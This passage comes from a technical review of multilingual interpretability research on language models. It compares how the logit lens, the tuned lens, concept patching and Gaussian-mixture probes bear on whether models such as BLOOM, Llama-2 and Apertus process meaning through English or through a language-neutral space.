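Even if every label is right, the mixture is not neutral. Chinese is BLOOM's second-largest language, but its middle layers decoded mainly to languages in Latin script, even for Chinese questions. The layers may favour a group of large European languages. Alternatively, Latin-script tokens may be the most common kind in BLOOM's vocabulary, so a lens returning near-random tokens would produce the same mixture. This second explanation is a real possibility because the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for BLOOM in other tests. Comparing the mixture with the languages in the whole vocabulary would help to separate the two explanations.

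The positions of language-specific neurons, which can be measured without the lens, give some support to neutrality. Kojima and colleagues found these neurons mostly in the first and last few layers, and any two languages shared fewer than 5% of them. The middle layers thus appear to do relatively little language-specific processing. But the distribution was similar in Llama-2, so it is also compatible with middle layers that lean towards English.

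### A shortcut past the final layers

Many of the wrong answers arose in a similar way. When Llama-2 was asked in Chinese for Canada's capital, its middle layers decoded to "Ottawa", but its output was the Chinese name for Toronto. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had retrieved the fact but failed to translate it, much like the translation barrier in Aya-23.

As a remedy, they replaced the last few layers with a single linear function. If $h^{(n)}$ is the hidden state at a late layer $n$ and $h^{(N)}$ the state at the final layer, the function is

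$$h^{(N)} \approx \beta W h^{(n)} + b$$

The matrix $W$ describes how the final state responds to small changes at layer $n$, averaged over questions that the model answers correctly. $W$ tends to underestimate the change, and the factor $\beta$ corrects for this. The team built a separate function for each language from 25 questions per relation. Each function starts at layer 21 in BLOOM and layer 30 in Llama-2. Average accuracy rose from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM and from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2.

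The gains by language are more informative than the averages. If the middle layers already favour English, English answers need the least conversion and should gain the least from a better final step. If the middle layers are neutral, English should gain about as much as the other languages. These are the gains in percentage points for the languages that the team tested in both models:

| Language of the question | BLOOM-560M | Llama-2-7B |
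|---|---|---|
| English | 11.4 | 3.7 |
| Spanish | 11.3 | 2.7 |
| French | 9.2 | 4.3 |
| Chinese | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Catalan | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Vietnamese | 5.6 | 4.3 |

In Llama-2, Chinese gained twice as much as English, and Japanese gained nearly as much as Chinese. In BLOOM, English gained the most. This fits the idea that BLOOM has to convert its answers into English, just as it does for any other language.

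This is only weak evidence, though, because the shortcut may help for reasons unrelated to language. Wang and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each language to maximise accuracy, and a simpler final step may just suit short factual answers. The shortcut also starts two layers after the English answer falls back, so it can't bypass the whole change of language.

### Moving a concept between prompts

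Activation patching avoids these problems because it measures the model's output. In their first patching experiment on Llama-2, Dumas and colleagues showed that the output language and the concept enter the hidden state at different layers. This left open whether the model has one representation of a concept for all languages, or a separate representation for each language and a separate translation step for each pair, such as German to Italian.

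They distinguished the two by averaging. If each language has its own version of a concept, the average of several versions should be a muddle that the model can't use. If the versions share a common core, the average should preserve it. Körner and colleagues, who later applied the method to EuroLLM, illustrate it with the concepts MILL and SKIRT:

1. The model receives a prompt with five solved translations from Spanish into English, followed by "molino", the Spanish word for "mill". The experimenter saves the hidden states of the last token of "molino" from some layer $j$ onwards.
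2. The experimenter does the same with the Polish word for "mill" in a prompt for translation from Polish into Russian, then averages the saved states layer by layer.
3. The model receives a new prompt with solved translations from Estonian into French, followed by "seelik", the Estonian word for "skirt". At the last token of "seelik", the experimenter overwrites the hidden states with the averages, from layer $j$ to the last layer.
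4. The model writes its answer. Without the patch, this should be the French word for "skirt". If the patch works, it is "moulin", the French word for "mill".

In symbols, with $S_1, \ldots, S_k$ for the source prompts and $T$ for the target prompt, the patch is

$$h_{\text{word}}^{(i)}(T) \leftarrow \frac{1}{k} \sum_{m=1}^{k} h_{\text{word}}^{(i)}(S_m) \quad \text{for all layers } i \geq j$$

The experimenter overwrites all the later layers because the model reads the concept from this position at several layers, so patching only one would leave some of the original concept in place.

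The output "moulin" is striking because none of the source prompts contains French. The patch supplies the concept, and the surrounding Estonian–French examples supply the output language. For this to work, the Spanish and Polish states must share something from which the model can produce French.

Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept's hidden states over five language pairs, none of which included English, and patched the result into a prompt for translation from French into Chinese. Llama-2 produced the new concept in Chinese and gave it a higher probability than when the patch came from a single pair. Averaging over five different prompts for the same pair did not raise the probability, so the improvement came from combining languages. The same improvement appeared in Aya-23-8B and several other models. The researchers also had models write dictionary definitions from the averaged states,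 and these were about as good as, or better than, definitions written from the word itself.

These results make a strict version of the second explanation very unlikely. They are less conclusive about neutrality, because averaging changes the states. Suppose that the hidden state for a concept $C$ in language $\ell$ has three parts, the meaning $z_C$, a lean $u$ that all languages share, and a lean $r_\ell$ towards the language itself:

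$$h_\ell(C) = z_C + u + r_\ell, \qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell} h_\ell(C) = z_C + u + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell} r_\ell$$

If the separate leans $r_\ell$ point in different directions, they largely cancel out, and the average is more neutral than any state the model produces on its own. A successful patch then shows that the model can use a neutral state, but doesn't show that its states are normally neutral. Averaging does not remove the common lean $u$. If the Spanish, Polish and Korean states all lean towards English, so does their average, even though no source prompt contained English.

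### A shared space early in EuroLLM's training

Körner and colleagues tested whether a model first builds separate representations for each language and merges them later. They applied concept patching, with 256 pairs of concepts from a dataset of human translations, to 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, which are copies of the model that its developers saved during training.

Körner and colleagues used a stricter design than the original. They excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from the source prompts, whereas Dumas and colleagues had Chinese among both the source and target languages. For translation from French into English, these exclusions left seven languages and 42 ordered pairs to average over. Körner and colleagues also checked the whole word the model wrote, not just its first token.

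The first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens, roughly 1% of EuroLLM's training. For most language pairs, at nearly all stages of training, the patched model produced the intended word at least as often as the unpatched model did when translating it normally. The shared space therefore appears early. Patches from other languages also never lagged far behind patches made only from English. One would expect them to if the model had first learned English concepts and attached the other languages later.

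Native speakers then classified the English and Chinese outputs, and the Russian outputs for 111 of the concepts. They distinguished exact matches, synonyms and several kinds of near miss, such as a broader term ("drink" for "liquor"), a neighbouring one ("dress" for "skirt") or the wrong grammatical form. Near misses were more common than completely wrong answers, which suggests that the averaged state often contains much of the meaning even when the model does not produce the exact word. Broader terms were more common than narrower ones, and Russian had more errors of grammatical form, probably because Russian words have many forms.

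The analysis also showed that some of the apparent improvement from averaging has little to do with better translation. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". EuroLLM translated it as "avocado" without the patch, but gave the expected "attorney" with the averaged patch. Other languages have separate words for the two meanings, so averaging across them removes the ambiguity. Similarly, the unpatched model copied the French "tour" into English, while the patched one wrote "tower". Dumas and colleagues interpreted the gain from averaging as a kind of majority vote among representations of the same concept. In these examples, averaging also affects which concept the model translates.

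### English patches against patches from other languages

Körner and colleagues included a control that tests more directly whether the model uses English as a pivot. They made a second set of patches from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. If English is the pivot, other patches should rarely work better than these, whatever the output language, because the model would not have to translate their content into English first.

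For English output, the English patches performed best at first, with the patches from other languages not far behind. For Russian and Chinese output, the English patches were as good as the others or worse. This surprised Körner and colleagues, who had expected both languages to be well aligned with English. One would also expect EuroLLM to pivot through English, because English was so prominent in its training data, especially in the translations.

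The comparison is not quite even, because the English patches came from one kind of prompt, while the others combined dozens of language pairs. An ambiguous English noun stays ambiguous in an English patch, whereas averaging over many languages tends to isolate one meaning. The English patches may have performed worse for that reason, not because the space is neutral. A fairer test would compare copying in English with copying in Spanish or Chinese, one language at a time, but Körner and colleagues did not include one.

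English also kept an advantage in ordinary translation. No patch into Russian or Chinese output did better than the unpatched model translating the same words from English. Even the English patches fell short of this baseline, so patching itself must reduce accuracy. In another control, where the source and target prompts used the same language pair, patching also often lowered accuracy, probably because the rest of the target prompt still carried traces of the original word.

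Even with these reservations, the result for Russian and Chinese is hard to reconcile with a strict English pivot. The main evidence for such a pivot is Schut and colleagues' finding that steering vectors made from English work best. The two experiments differ in model, task and method, since patching replaces the representation of a single word and steering adds a topic to a whole sentence. The early advantage of English patches for English output also counts against perfect neutrality, because in a neutral space the source language should not matter for any output.

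Körner and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Apertus-8B and on OLMo-2-7B, whose training text was English with only accidental traces of other languages. Patches from other languages worked in both models. In OLMo-2, English patches were generally better, especially early in training, while in Apertus the gap was much smaller. One would expect this difference if multilingual text makes the space more neutral. But the team tested these two models only with English output, where English patches have an advantage anyway. Nobody has yet reported results for Apertus with Russian or Chinese output, which would be more revealing. The first available Apertus checkpoint also comes after 210 billion tokens, when patching already worked about as well as it ever would, so it provides little evidence about how early the shared space forms.

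### Grammar as well as nouns

All of these patching experiments used single nouns. Dumas and colleagues chose theirs from a list of 200 drawable things, and Körner and colleagues needed concepts with a translation in every language they studied. Such words are the most likely to share a representation across languages. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test concepts particular to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

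Grammar is a harder case, because grammatical categories differ between languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for number, gender, tense and other categories in Aya-23-8B and Llama-3-8B, across the 23 languages Aya-23 supports. They trained a classifier for each category and language on the hidden states of layer 16, the middle of both models. Then they used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden states into features and identified the 32 that most influenced each classifier.

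The languages shared up to half of these features for the same category. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Removing the features shared by at least two languages brought the classifiers close to chance. In Llama-3, removing only the most widely shared quarter of them had nearly the same effect, leaving average accuracy at 64%, compared with 61% after removing them all.

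The team also changed single features while a model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often turned present tense into past tense, or "he" into "she", usually without affecting other grammatical categories. It did not work for every category, and the team had to adjust the strength of the change for each category and language. In a perfectly neutral space, the same strength should have worked for a category in all languages.

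The overlap was largely the same in Aya-23 and Llama-3, so balanced training does not seem necessary for shared grammar. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that the common language of these models consists of concepts rather than English words, but they still expect the concepts to be biased towards English in models trained mostly on English text. Their method could not easily detect such a bias because they also trained the autoencoders mostly on English text. The autoencoders might miss a feature that matters only in Japanese or Korean, which would make the overlap look larger than it is.

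### Unequal distances within the shared space

In EuroLLM, patching improved English output the most, Chinese less and Russian least, the same order as their shares of the training text. The input language mattered much less, except for Swahili, which is not in EuroLLM's training data and gave erratic results. Körner and colleagues conclude that each language's alignment with the shared space depends on how much text in that language the model has seen. A space that aligns better with some languages than others is shared but not strictly neutral.

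The amount of text may not be the only cause. *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, a bachelor's thesis by Ramos Fernandez (2026), studies how Tiny Aya and Olmo 3, a mostly English model, represent whole sentences. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ramos Fernandez trained a linear classifier on the hidden states in one language and applied it to the same sentence pairs in another. If a model represents the relation in the same way in both languages, the classifier should work without changes.

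In Tiny Aya, classifiers trained on one language often failed on another, and some scored lower than they would have by always guessing the most common answer. After two rounds of further training on the new language, most worked well, although their weights had hardly changed. The model therefore represents the relation in similar but not identical ways across languages, with the closest match in the middle layers.

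English, Spanish and Dutch formed a close group, while Japanese stood apart. According to developers' figures cited by Ramos Fernandez, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese each make up 1.6% to 1.8% of Tiny Aya's training data, so a lack of Japanese text can't explain the difference. Japanese script and grammar are more likely causes, although the Japanese dataset also has its own labels, which differ from the English ones for 13% of the sentence pairs.

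## Whether different probes detect the same latent language

Nearly all the evidence for several pivot languages, and much of the evidence for English as the pivot, comes from the logit lens. The evidence for language-neutral middle layers comes more from comparing and patching hidden states. Some of the dispute among the three positions could therefore come from the choice of probe, because two sensible probes can assign different languages to the same hidden state.

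### One hidden state, two answers

Suppose that a hidden state can vary along four directions, all at right angles to one another and of length one. The direction $c$ stands for the concept of a flower, and $e_{\text{en}}$, $e_{\text{fr}}$ and $e_{\text{zh}}$ stand for English, French and Chinese. The rows of the unembedding for "flower", "fleur" and 花 are

$$u_{\text{en}} = 1.5c + e_{\text{en}}, \qquad u_{\text{fr}} = 1.0c + e_{\text{fr}}, \qquad u_{\text{zh}} = 0.5c + e_{\text{zh}}$$

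The English word has the strongest link to the concept, perhaps because that word appeared most often in the training data. The hidden state $h = 2c$ contains the concept but no language component. The logit lens multiplies it by the three rows to get scores of 3, 2 and 1, which the softmax turns into about 67% English, 24% French and 9% Chinese.

Another kind of probe compares the hidden state with typical hidden states for text in each language. Suppose the states for English, French and Chinese text form three equally spread clusters, centred at $2c + e_{\text{en}}$, $2c + e_{\text{fr}}$ and $2c + e_{\text{zh}}$. The state $2c$ is at distance 1 from every centre, so this probe gives each language a probability of one third.

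Both results are correct. The English word is the easiest to read out of this state, but the state is no closer to English text than to French or Chinese text.

The two probes can even rank different languages first. When a little French is added, making the state $h = 2c + 0.5e_{\text{fr}}$, the lens still ranks English first, with 57% to French's 35%. The other probe gives French 45% and English 27% if the clusters are Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction.

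Percentages from the logit lens also depend on the length of the hidden state. Lengthening it to $h = 4c$ without changing its direction raises the share of English from 67% to 87%. Schut and colleagues include a normalisation step, which controls the length, but *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* uses hidden states from before normalisation. The two studies' probabilities for Aya-23 are therefore not directly comparable.

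### The logit lens on BLOOM and the tuned lens

For BLOOM, the logit lens has a more basic problem. The final hidden state is the sum of a middle one and everything that the later layers add to it:

$$h^{(m)} = h^{(j)} + \sum_{k=j+1}^{m} f_k$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the later layers' updates to zero. This does little harm if those updates are close to zero on average. If they aren't, the unembedding receives a kind of vector it wasn't trained to decode.

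In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Nora Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of BLOOM's layers, the logit lens often returned the input token instead of a plausible next token. In GPT-Neo, it favoured certain tokens regardless of the text. Averaged over many texts, its predicted distribution differed from that of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by less than 0.01 bits.

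This weakens Wang and colleagues' evidence for a neutral space in BLOOM, because they used the same 560-million-parameter version. However, their prompts ended in a colon, so an echo of the input would have been punctuation, not a mixture of European words. The correct answers also rose in rank from layer 15, so the lens must have detected something there. Still, a method that fails so often on this model is a risky basis for inferring the language of BLOOM's middle layers.

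The tuned lens corrects the hidden state before decoding it:

$$P_{\text{tuned}}(t \mid h^{(j)}) = P_{\text{lens}}(t \mid A_j h^{(j)} + b_j)$$

The vector $b_j$ corrects for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_j$ corrects for changes in the coordinate system between layers. Training adjusts both to match the lens's output as closely as possible to the model's final prediction. For BLOOM-560M, the tuned lens gave much better predictions than the plain lens. Some evidence also suggests that the tuned lens uses the same information as the model. When Belrose and colleagues removed single directions from the hidden states of a Pythia model, the effects on the lens and on the model's output had a correlation of 0.89.

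The training target is a problem for research on latent languages. Belrose and colleagues call a lens biased if it gives some tokens more probability on average than the final layer does. But a model that really passes through English on the way to Chinese would have English words in its middle layers and not in its output. A lens that learns to remove this difference could also remove the evidence of the English pivot.

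Suppose that the hidden state in the worked example is $2c + g$, where $g$ means "answer in Chinese" and is at right angles to all three output vectors. The plain lens can't detect $g$ and still gives English 67%. But $g$ is useful for predicting the final output, so the tuned lens will learn to convert it into a Chinese component, for example $3e_{\text{zh}}$. The scores for English, French and Chinese are then 3, 2 and 4, which gives Chinese 67% and English 24%. The model has not yet produced anything Chinese at this layer, but the tuned lens has used a signal about the language to come. Patching experiments on Llama-2 suggest that such a signal is present before the concept is.

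### Clusters of hidden states

Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, avoid the unembedding altogether. They ran 100 parallel sentences in nine languages through BLOOM-1.7B and mGPT, another multilingual model. At each layer they fitted a Gaussian mixture, which describes the hidden states for each language $\ell$ as a cluster with a centre $\mu_\ell$ and a spread $\Sigma_\ell$. With $\mathcal{N}$ for the Gaussian density, the probability that a hidden state belongs to a language is

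$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{k} \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}$$

Shani and Basirat conclude that BLOOM's middle layers form a shared space with no dominant language. If BLOOM used English as its latent language, many French or Arabic words should fall into the English cluster. In layers 5 to 18, words from other languages had an average probability of about 0.10 of belonging to that cluster. The figure was 0.11 for French and Spanish, 0.12 for Portuguese and 0.13 for Hindi. In the first and last layers, it was close to zero for every language.

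These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a probe that could not distinguish the nine languages at all would give each one 1/9, or 0.11. The scores also imply that the probe gave a word's own language only about 20% on average in these layers. Shani and Basirat count 41–84% of words in the right cluster for the same layers, which is hard to reconcile with that average. Either the languages merge in these layers, or the probe has lost the information that separates them.

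Hindi has the highest score, although BLOOM was trained on far less Hindi than English. Shani and Basirat suspect that Devanagari punctuation or poor tokenization is responsible. The tokens that fell most clearly into another language's cluster were mainly punctuation marks and proper names. Among English and French nouns, they were mostly cognates and loanwords such as "club". A word can therefore fall into another language's cluster because it looks the same in both languages.

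A Gaussian mixture can also miss a pivot. The experimenter fits the French cluster to hidden states for French text, so if all of these lean towards English, the centre of the cluster does too. Suppose that French states lie around $2c + e_{\text{fr}} + 2e_{\text{en}}$. The probe will normally classify a new state at this point as French, even though its English component is twice as large as its French one and the logit lens gives English 87%. The mixture can therefore detect a French word whose state leans unusually far towards English, but not a lean that all French words share.

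### Three probes on the same models

Bayazit and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture on up to 12 models and 27 languages. The models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, include Llama-2, Aya-23, EuroLLM and Apertus. Because some of the training mixtures are unpublished, the team ranked the models by their accuracy on questions in many languages. Llama-3.1 scored 48.9%, EuroLLM 43.3% and Aya-23 40.1%, so the ranking reflects ability more than balance in the training data.

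For translation prompts, the team used the summed-token measure from the Llama-2 experiment, then divided each sum by the total for all candidates to get a distribution over languages. This division can exaggerate small differences. If the English word has a probability of 2% and the Chinese word 1%, English gets 67% after the division, although 97% of the original probability is on other tokens.

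Sentences and exam questions have no list of right answers, so the team instead generated short continuations from each middle layer with the plain or the tuned lens and used a language-identification program to classify them. They applied both this method and the Gaussian mixture at five token positions from the midpoint of the prompt onwards. These results therefore describe a model that is still reading a Turkish or Hindi question, rather than one that is about to translate a word.

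They compared the resulting distributions with three main measures. Dominance is the highest probability that any language receives:

$$D = \max_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} q(\ell)$$

A pivot occurs when the leading language is not the language of the task. The pivot rate is the share of $N$ prompts where this happens, with $\ell_x$ for the language of prompt $x$:

$$P = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_{\ell} q_x(\ell) \neq \ell_x\right]$$

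Agreement is the share of prompts for which two probes $a$ and $b$ have the same leading language:

$$A = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_{\ell} q_{a,x}(\ell) = \arg\max_{\ell} q_{b,x}(\ell)\right]$$

The two probes give different results in the worked example with a little French added when French is the task language. The logit lens detects a pivot to English with a dominance of 0.57, but the Gaussian clusters detect no pivot.

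On the exam questions, the plain logit lens gave English much more probability than the Gaussian mixture did, especially between halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, where the logit lens still showed a lot of English while the mixture already favoured the language of the question. In Apertus, both methods gave English little probability in the late layers. The tuned lens generally moved probability towards the language of the question. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that it partly collapses the middle layers onto the final language, as Wendler and colleagues had warned earlier.

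The three models from the translation test also differed under the Gaussian mixture:

| Model | English word in translation (logit lens) | Dominance on questions (Gaussian mixture) | Pivots on questions (Gaussian mixture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | strong competitor | drops early, then recovers | to English and other languages |
| Aya-23-8B | weaker | drops early, then recovers | temporary rise in pivots to English |
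| Apertus-8B | weaker still | low until the late layers | almost all to languages other than English |

The rise in Aya-23 is the best evidence for English in this comparison. The mixture does not use the unembedding, so the English word's advantage in decoding can't have caused the rise. The probe's blind spot would also tend to hide a general lean towards English. But the rise is temporary, which is more consistent with English mattering during one phase than with the model working in English throughout.

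Apertus's pivots to languages other than English are harder to interpret. The candidates were the ten languages of the questions, plus English. For a Turkish question, nine of the ten possible pivots are to languages other than English, so random guessing would also produce mostly non-English pivots. Many of Apertus's pivots may be close to guesses, since dominance was low until the late layers. The result is evidence against a special role for English, but it does not establish that any other language has one.

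In the late layers of the most multilingual models, one other language sometimes had a higher probability in the mixture than the language of the question. This is closer to what we would expect if the models used several pivot languages. But that other language may differ between prompts, and Bayazit and colleagues do not report whether it is related to the language of the question.

Whether the questions were about science, social science or the humanities made little difference. The number of candidate languages mattered more. With 21 candidates instead of nine, dominance was generally lower and pivots were more frequent, as expected when the probability is spread over more options. Pivot rates are therefore hard to compare between experiments that use different lists of languages.

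### Changes during training

Bayazit and colleagues also applied the probes to ten checkpoints of the mostly English OLMo-2 and ten of Apertus. The checkpoints run from 210 billion to about 4 trillion tokens, roughly the first quarter of Apertus's training. They counted only confident pivots, in which the leading language has a probability of at least 0.6, to exclude small fluctuations.

In OLMo-2, the Gaussian mixture showed high dominance from the first checkpoint and few confident pivots, whereas the logit lens showed a moderate and slowly rising number of them. The model thus kept the languages in separate regions, but its middle layers still decoded partly into other languages. Bayazit and colleagues attribute this to an English bias in decoding.

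In Apertus, the results of both probes changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of the way through this period, or at roughly 1 to 1.7 trillion tokens. Dominance in the late layers then reached about 0.9. But the two probes seldom identified the same leading language at any stage, and they agreed even less often in Apertus than in OLMo-2.

The sharp change in Apertus does not coincide with the appearance of a shared space, since Körner and colleagues' patches into English already worked at 210 billion tokens. Most of the later change the probes detect is in the late layers, so it may reflect how the model selects an output language more than how it represents concepts.

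Instruction tuning had much smaller effects. The base and instruction-tuned versions gave broadly similar results, with no systematic shift towards English. Bayazit and colleagues had expected instruction tuning to increase English dominance, because instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining data. The similar results make it somewhat safer to compare experiments on base models with experiments on chat models of this size.

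### When a probe discards the language

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found a likely reason for BLOOM's near-random scores. They compared four measures of cross-lingual sharing on 21 base models from five families. BLOOM was the only balanced model from this debate that they tested.

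The problem starts with Shani and Basirat's first step, principal component analysis, which reduces hidden states with thousands of entries to the directions along which they vary most. The researchers kept enough directions to cover 98% of the variance. Hidden states are often anisotropic, meaning that they point in similar directions and vary mainly along only a few directions. In the middle of BLOOM-1.7B, two directions out of 2,048 were enough to cover 98% of the variance.

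These two directions contain almost no information about the language. Holmström and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell ten languages apart. In the middle layers of every BLOOM model with at least 1.1 billion parameters, accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing when the classifiers had only the main directions, and about 99% when they had only the directions that the analysis discards. The Gaussian mixture confused the languages because its inputs no longer distinguished them.

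One of the four measures builds on this mixture and counts how many tokens fit a foreign language's cluster better than their own. Another, called interlingual local overlap (ILO), uses the complete hidden state. For each token, it finds the five most similar tokens in the whole collection and checks whether at least three other languages are among them. It combines the share of such tokens with the number of other languages that appear in any of these neighbourhoods, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives average accuracy in other languages after fine-tuning on English tasks alone:

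| Model | Directions kept | Tokens that fit a foreign cluster better | ILO | Transfer from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 20 of 1,024 | 21% | 0.25 | 44% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 2 of 4,096 | 79% | 0.40 | 60% |
| XGLM-4.5B | 1,702 of 2,048 | 3% | 0.44 | 55% |
| OPT-6.7B | 3,477 of 4,096 | 3% | 0.15 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 of 4,096 | 90% | 0.63 | 67% |

XGLM is a multilingual model and OPT is a mostly English one, but the mixture does not distinguish between them, while ILO and transfer both do so clearly. The 90% for Qwen3 is also exactly what guessing among ten languages would give.

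Across the 21 models, ILO had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer, compared with 0.52 for the mixture. It was the only one of the four measures whose correlation persisted after controls for model size, model family and task. But it measures only sharing, so it can't distinguish a neutral space from one centred on English.

Bayazit and colleagues used the same 98% rule. If Apertus's hidden states collapse onto a few directions, as those of BLOOM and Qwen3 do, its early and middle layers should show low dominance and its pivots should be scattered. OLMo-2's high dominance would fit the pattern of OPT, the other mostly English model, in which the languages stay separate. This is conjecture, because Bayazit and colleagues do not report how many directions they kept in either model.

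Anisotropy also affects cosine similarity. In BLOOM-560M, two random hidden states have an average cosine of 0.86 at the layer where sharing, as measured by the mixture, is highest. So Wang and colleagues' value of about 0.8 for the same fact in two languages is not, by itself, evidence of shared meaning. Their comparison with questions that have different answers is more useful, because anisotropy raises the similarity of both kinds of pair.

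They also chose a model with relatively little sharing. ILO is 0.25 in BLOOM-560M and rises steadily with size to 0.40 in the largest version Holmström and colleagues tested. After instruction tuning, it changed only modestly in the larger models but rose to 0.37 in BLOOM-560M. That rise doesn't contradict the small effect Bayazit and colleagues found, since nearly all of their models are much larger.

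Other geometric measures give a different picture of BLOOM again. Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, measured how much a small classifier could reduce the uncertainty about a token's language:

$$I = 1 - \frac{H(\text{language} \mid h)}{H(\text{language})}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, computed with and without access to the hidden state. This share rose with depth in BLOOM-1.7B, which suggests that the languages move steadily apart. Shani and Basirat instead found that they merge in the middle layers and then separate again. Part of the difference may come from the methods, because Basirat kept at least 95% of the variance in the simplification step and used a classifier that can learn more complicated boundaries than a Gaussian mixture.

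Basirat also measured the divergence between BLOOM's hidden states for each language and those for English. If BLOOM translated into English internally, this divergence should shrink in the middle layers, but it grew. This measure also gives no sign of an English pivot, but the languages' representations look less shared than the neutral position would suggest.

### Which claims survive a change of probe

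The claim that English is present in the middle layers holds up best across probes in models trained mostly on English. The logit lens and the Gaussian mixture both detect English in Llama-2, although the mixture also detects other languages. *Language Defaults Before Content* reports that when Gemma 3 translates into Norwegian, the lens's probability for Latin script rises from about 50% at layer 15 to 94% at layer 19. The rise starts at the layer where patching switches the output to English. German and French also use Latin script, though, so the rise may not be specific to English.

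The evidence for Aya-23 still supports a weaker claim, because the lens and the mixture both detect English at some point, and steering with English vectors worked best in a test that did not depend on decoding. But the measured amount of English depends heavily on the probe, so figures such as the 50% of generated words in Schut and colleagues' experiment reflect the choice of lens as much as the model. For Apertus, the probes agree mainly that English has little influence in the late layers.

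The claim that balanced models use several pivots has hardly been tested this way. Zhong and colleagues used the logit lens on their Japanese–English models, as did the study of Japanese in Aya-23. In the worked example, the lens returns a language whenever that language's word is strongly linked to the concept, so it could return Japanese for a model trained on a lot of Japanese even if the model doesn't pass through Japanese. The order of languages in the cascade is harder to explain this way because it changes with the source and target. A Gaussian mixture on LLM-jp-3 could help test the claim, as long as it kept enough directions to distinguish Japanese from Chinese.

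Three findings remove much of the support for the claim that BLOOM's middle layers are neutral. The logit lens often fails on this model, the Gaussian mixture discards most of the information about language, and a linear classifier on the full hidden state identifies the language with at least 96% accuracy at every layer. The classifier result does not refute the claim, because a neutral space can contain a label for the language alongside a meaning that all languages share. The geometric measures consistently show that other languages are not drawn towards English in BLOOM.

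Shared representations are the most robust finding, because ILO detects them in BLOOM without using the unembedding or the 98% rule. Concept patching in EuroLLM supports the same conclusion by changing what the model writes.

There is no ground truth for judging which probe is correct. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they can document disagreement between the probes but can't say which, if any, best reflects the model's computation. Holmström and colleagues use transfer between languages as a benchmark, but they don't treat it as ground truth for sharing, since it also depends on vocabulary overlap and the amount of training text. Patching comes closer to testing what the model uses, but Bayazit and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so it is unclear which of the three probes would match its results in Aya-23 or Apertus.

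## Whether English leads because of its share of the training text

The logit lens and the Gaussian mixture often disagree, but both detect English in the middle layers of Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. The obvious explanation is that English leads because the model has seen so much of it. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) uses the logit lens to follow translation during multilingual pretraining. English words generally had higher log-probabilities even when English was neither the source nor the target language, which the paper attributes to the dominance of English in the training data. Testing this causal claim means changing the English share and checking whether English's lead changes too.

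### Why released models cannot answer the question

Let $E$ be the pull of English in a model's middle layers, however one measures it. It may depend on the English share $s$ and on everything else about the model, $X$, so that $E = f(s, X)$. The difference between two released models A and B is then

$$E_A - E_B = \left[f(s_A, X_A) - f(s_B, X_A)\right] + \left[f(s_B, X_A) - f(s_B, X_B)\right]$$

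The first bracket is the effect of English's share of the training text, and the second is the effect of everything else. Comparing released models gives only the sum of the two.

Llama-2 and Apertus differ in much more than their share of English training text. English is a stronger competitor in Llama-2, which has the higher share, but Apertus was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, compared with Llama-2's two trillion, and with a different tokenizer and different data filters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also describe a new activation function, a newer optimizer and a training objective designed to limit memorisation in Apertus. Other pairs of models differ in size, instruction tuning or the amount of translated text in their training data.

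EuroLLM's developers cut the English share during training and kept the same architecture and tokenizer, so comparing the model before and after the cut could help show whether that share matters. However, the language pairs in the translated text changed at about the same point, so any later change in the middle layers could come from either.

### Apertus as a counterexample

Results for Apertus are some evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which the English share alone determines a model's pull towards English. Apertus has an English share of about 56%, compared with 48% for EuroLLM over its whole training and 30% for BLOOM, so it should lean towards English more than either. But its English pull is weak under both the logit lens and the Gaussian mixture, and weaker than that of Aya-23, whose English share is unknown. This does not refute the explanation, because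 nobody has ranked Apertus, EuroLLM and BLOOM with one reliable probe.

Bayazit and colleagues also found that both probes' results for Apertus shifted sharply within the first training stage, while the proportions of the languages were fixed. The same share of English can therefore go with quite different probe results, at least in the late layers. They conclude that a model's multilinguality does not by itself predict what happens at each layer, although they measure multilinguality by test scores, not by training text.

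Another possible explanation is that English loses its lead once a model has enough text to learn other languages well, whatever percentage that text makes up. Apertus was trained on about 8 trillion tokens of English, more than four times as many as Llama-2, so a large amount of English is not enough to produce a strong pull toward English. But Apertus was also trained on roughly 300 times as much Chinese as Llama-2. The English share would then matter mainly because more English leaves less room for everything else in a training set of a given size.

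### Five mixtures with one model design

Researchers can remove the second bracket from the equation by training models that differ only in their mixture. Abir Harrasse, Florent Draye and colleagues did this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained five GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Each model saw about 3.55 billion tokens:

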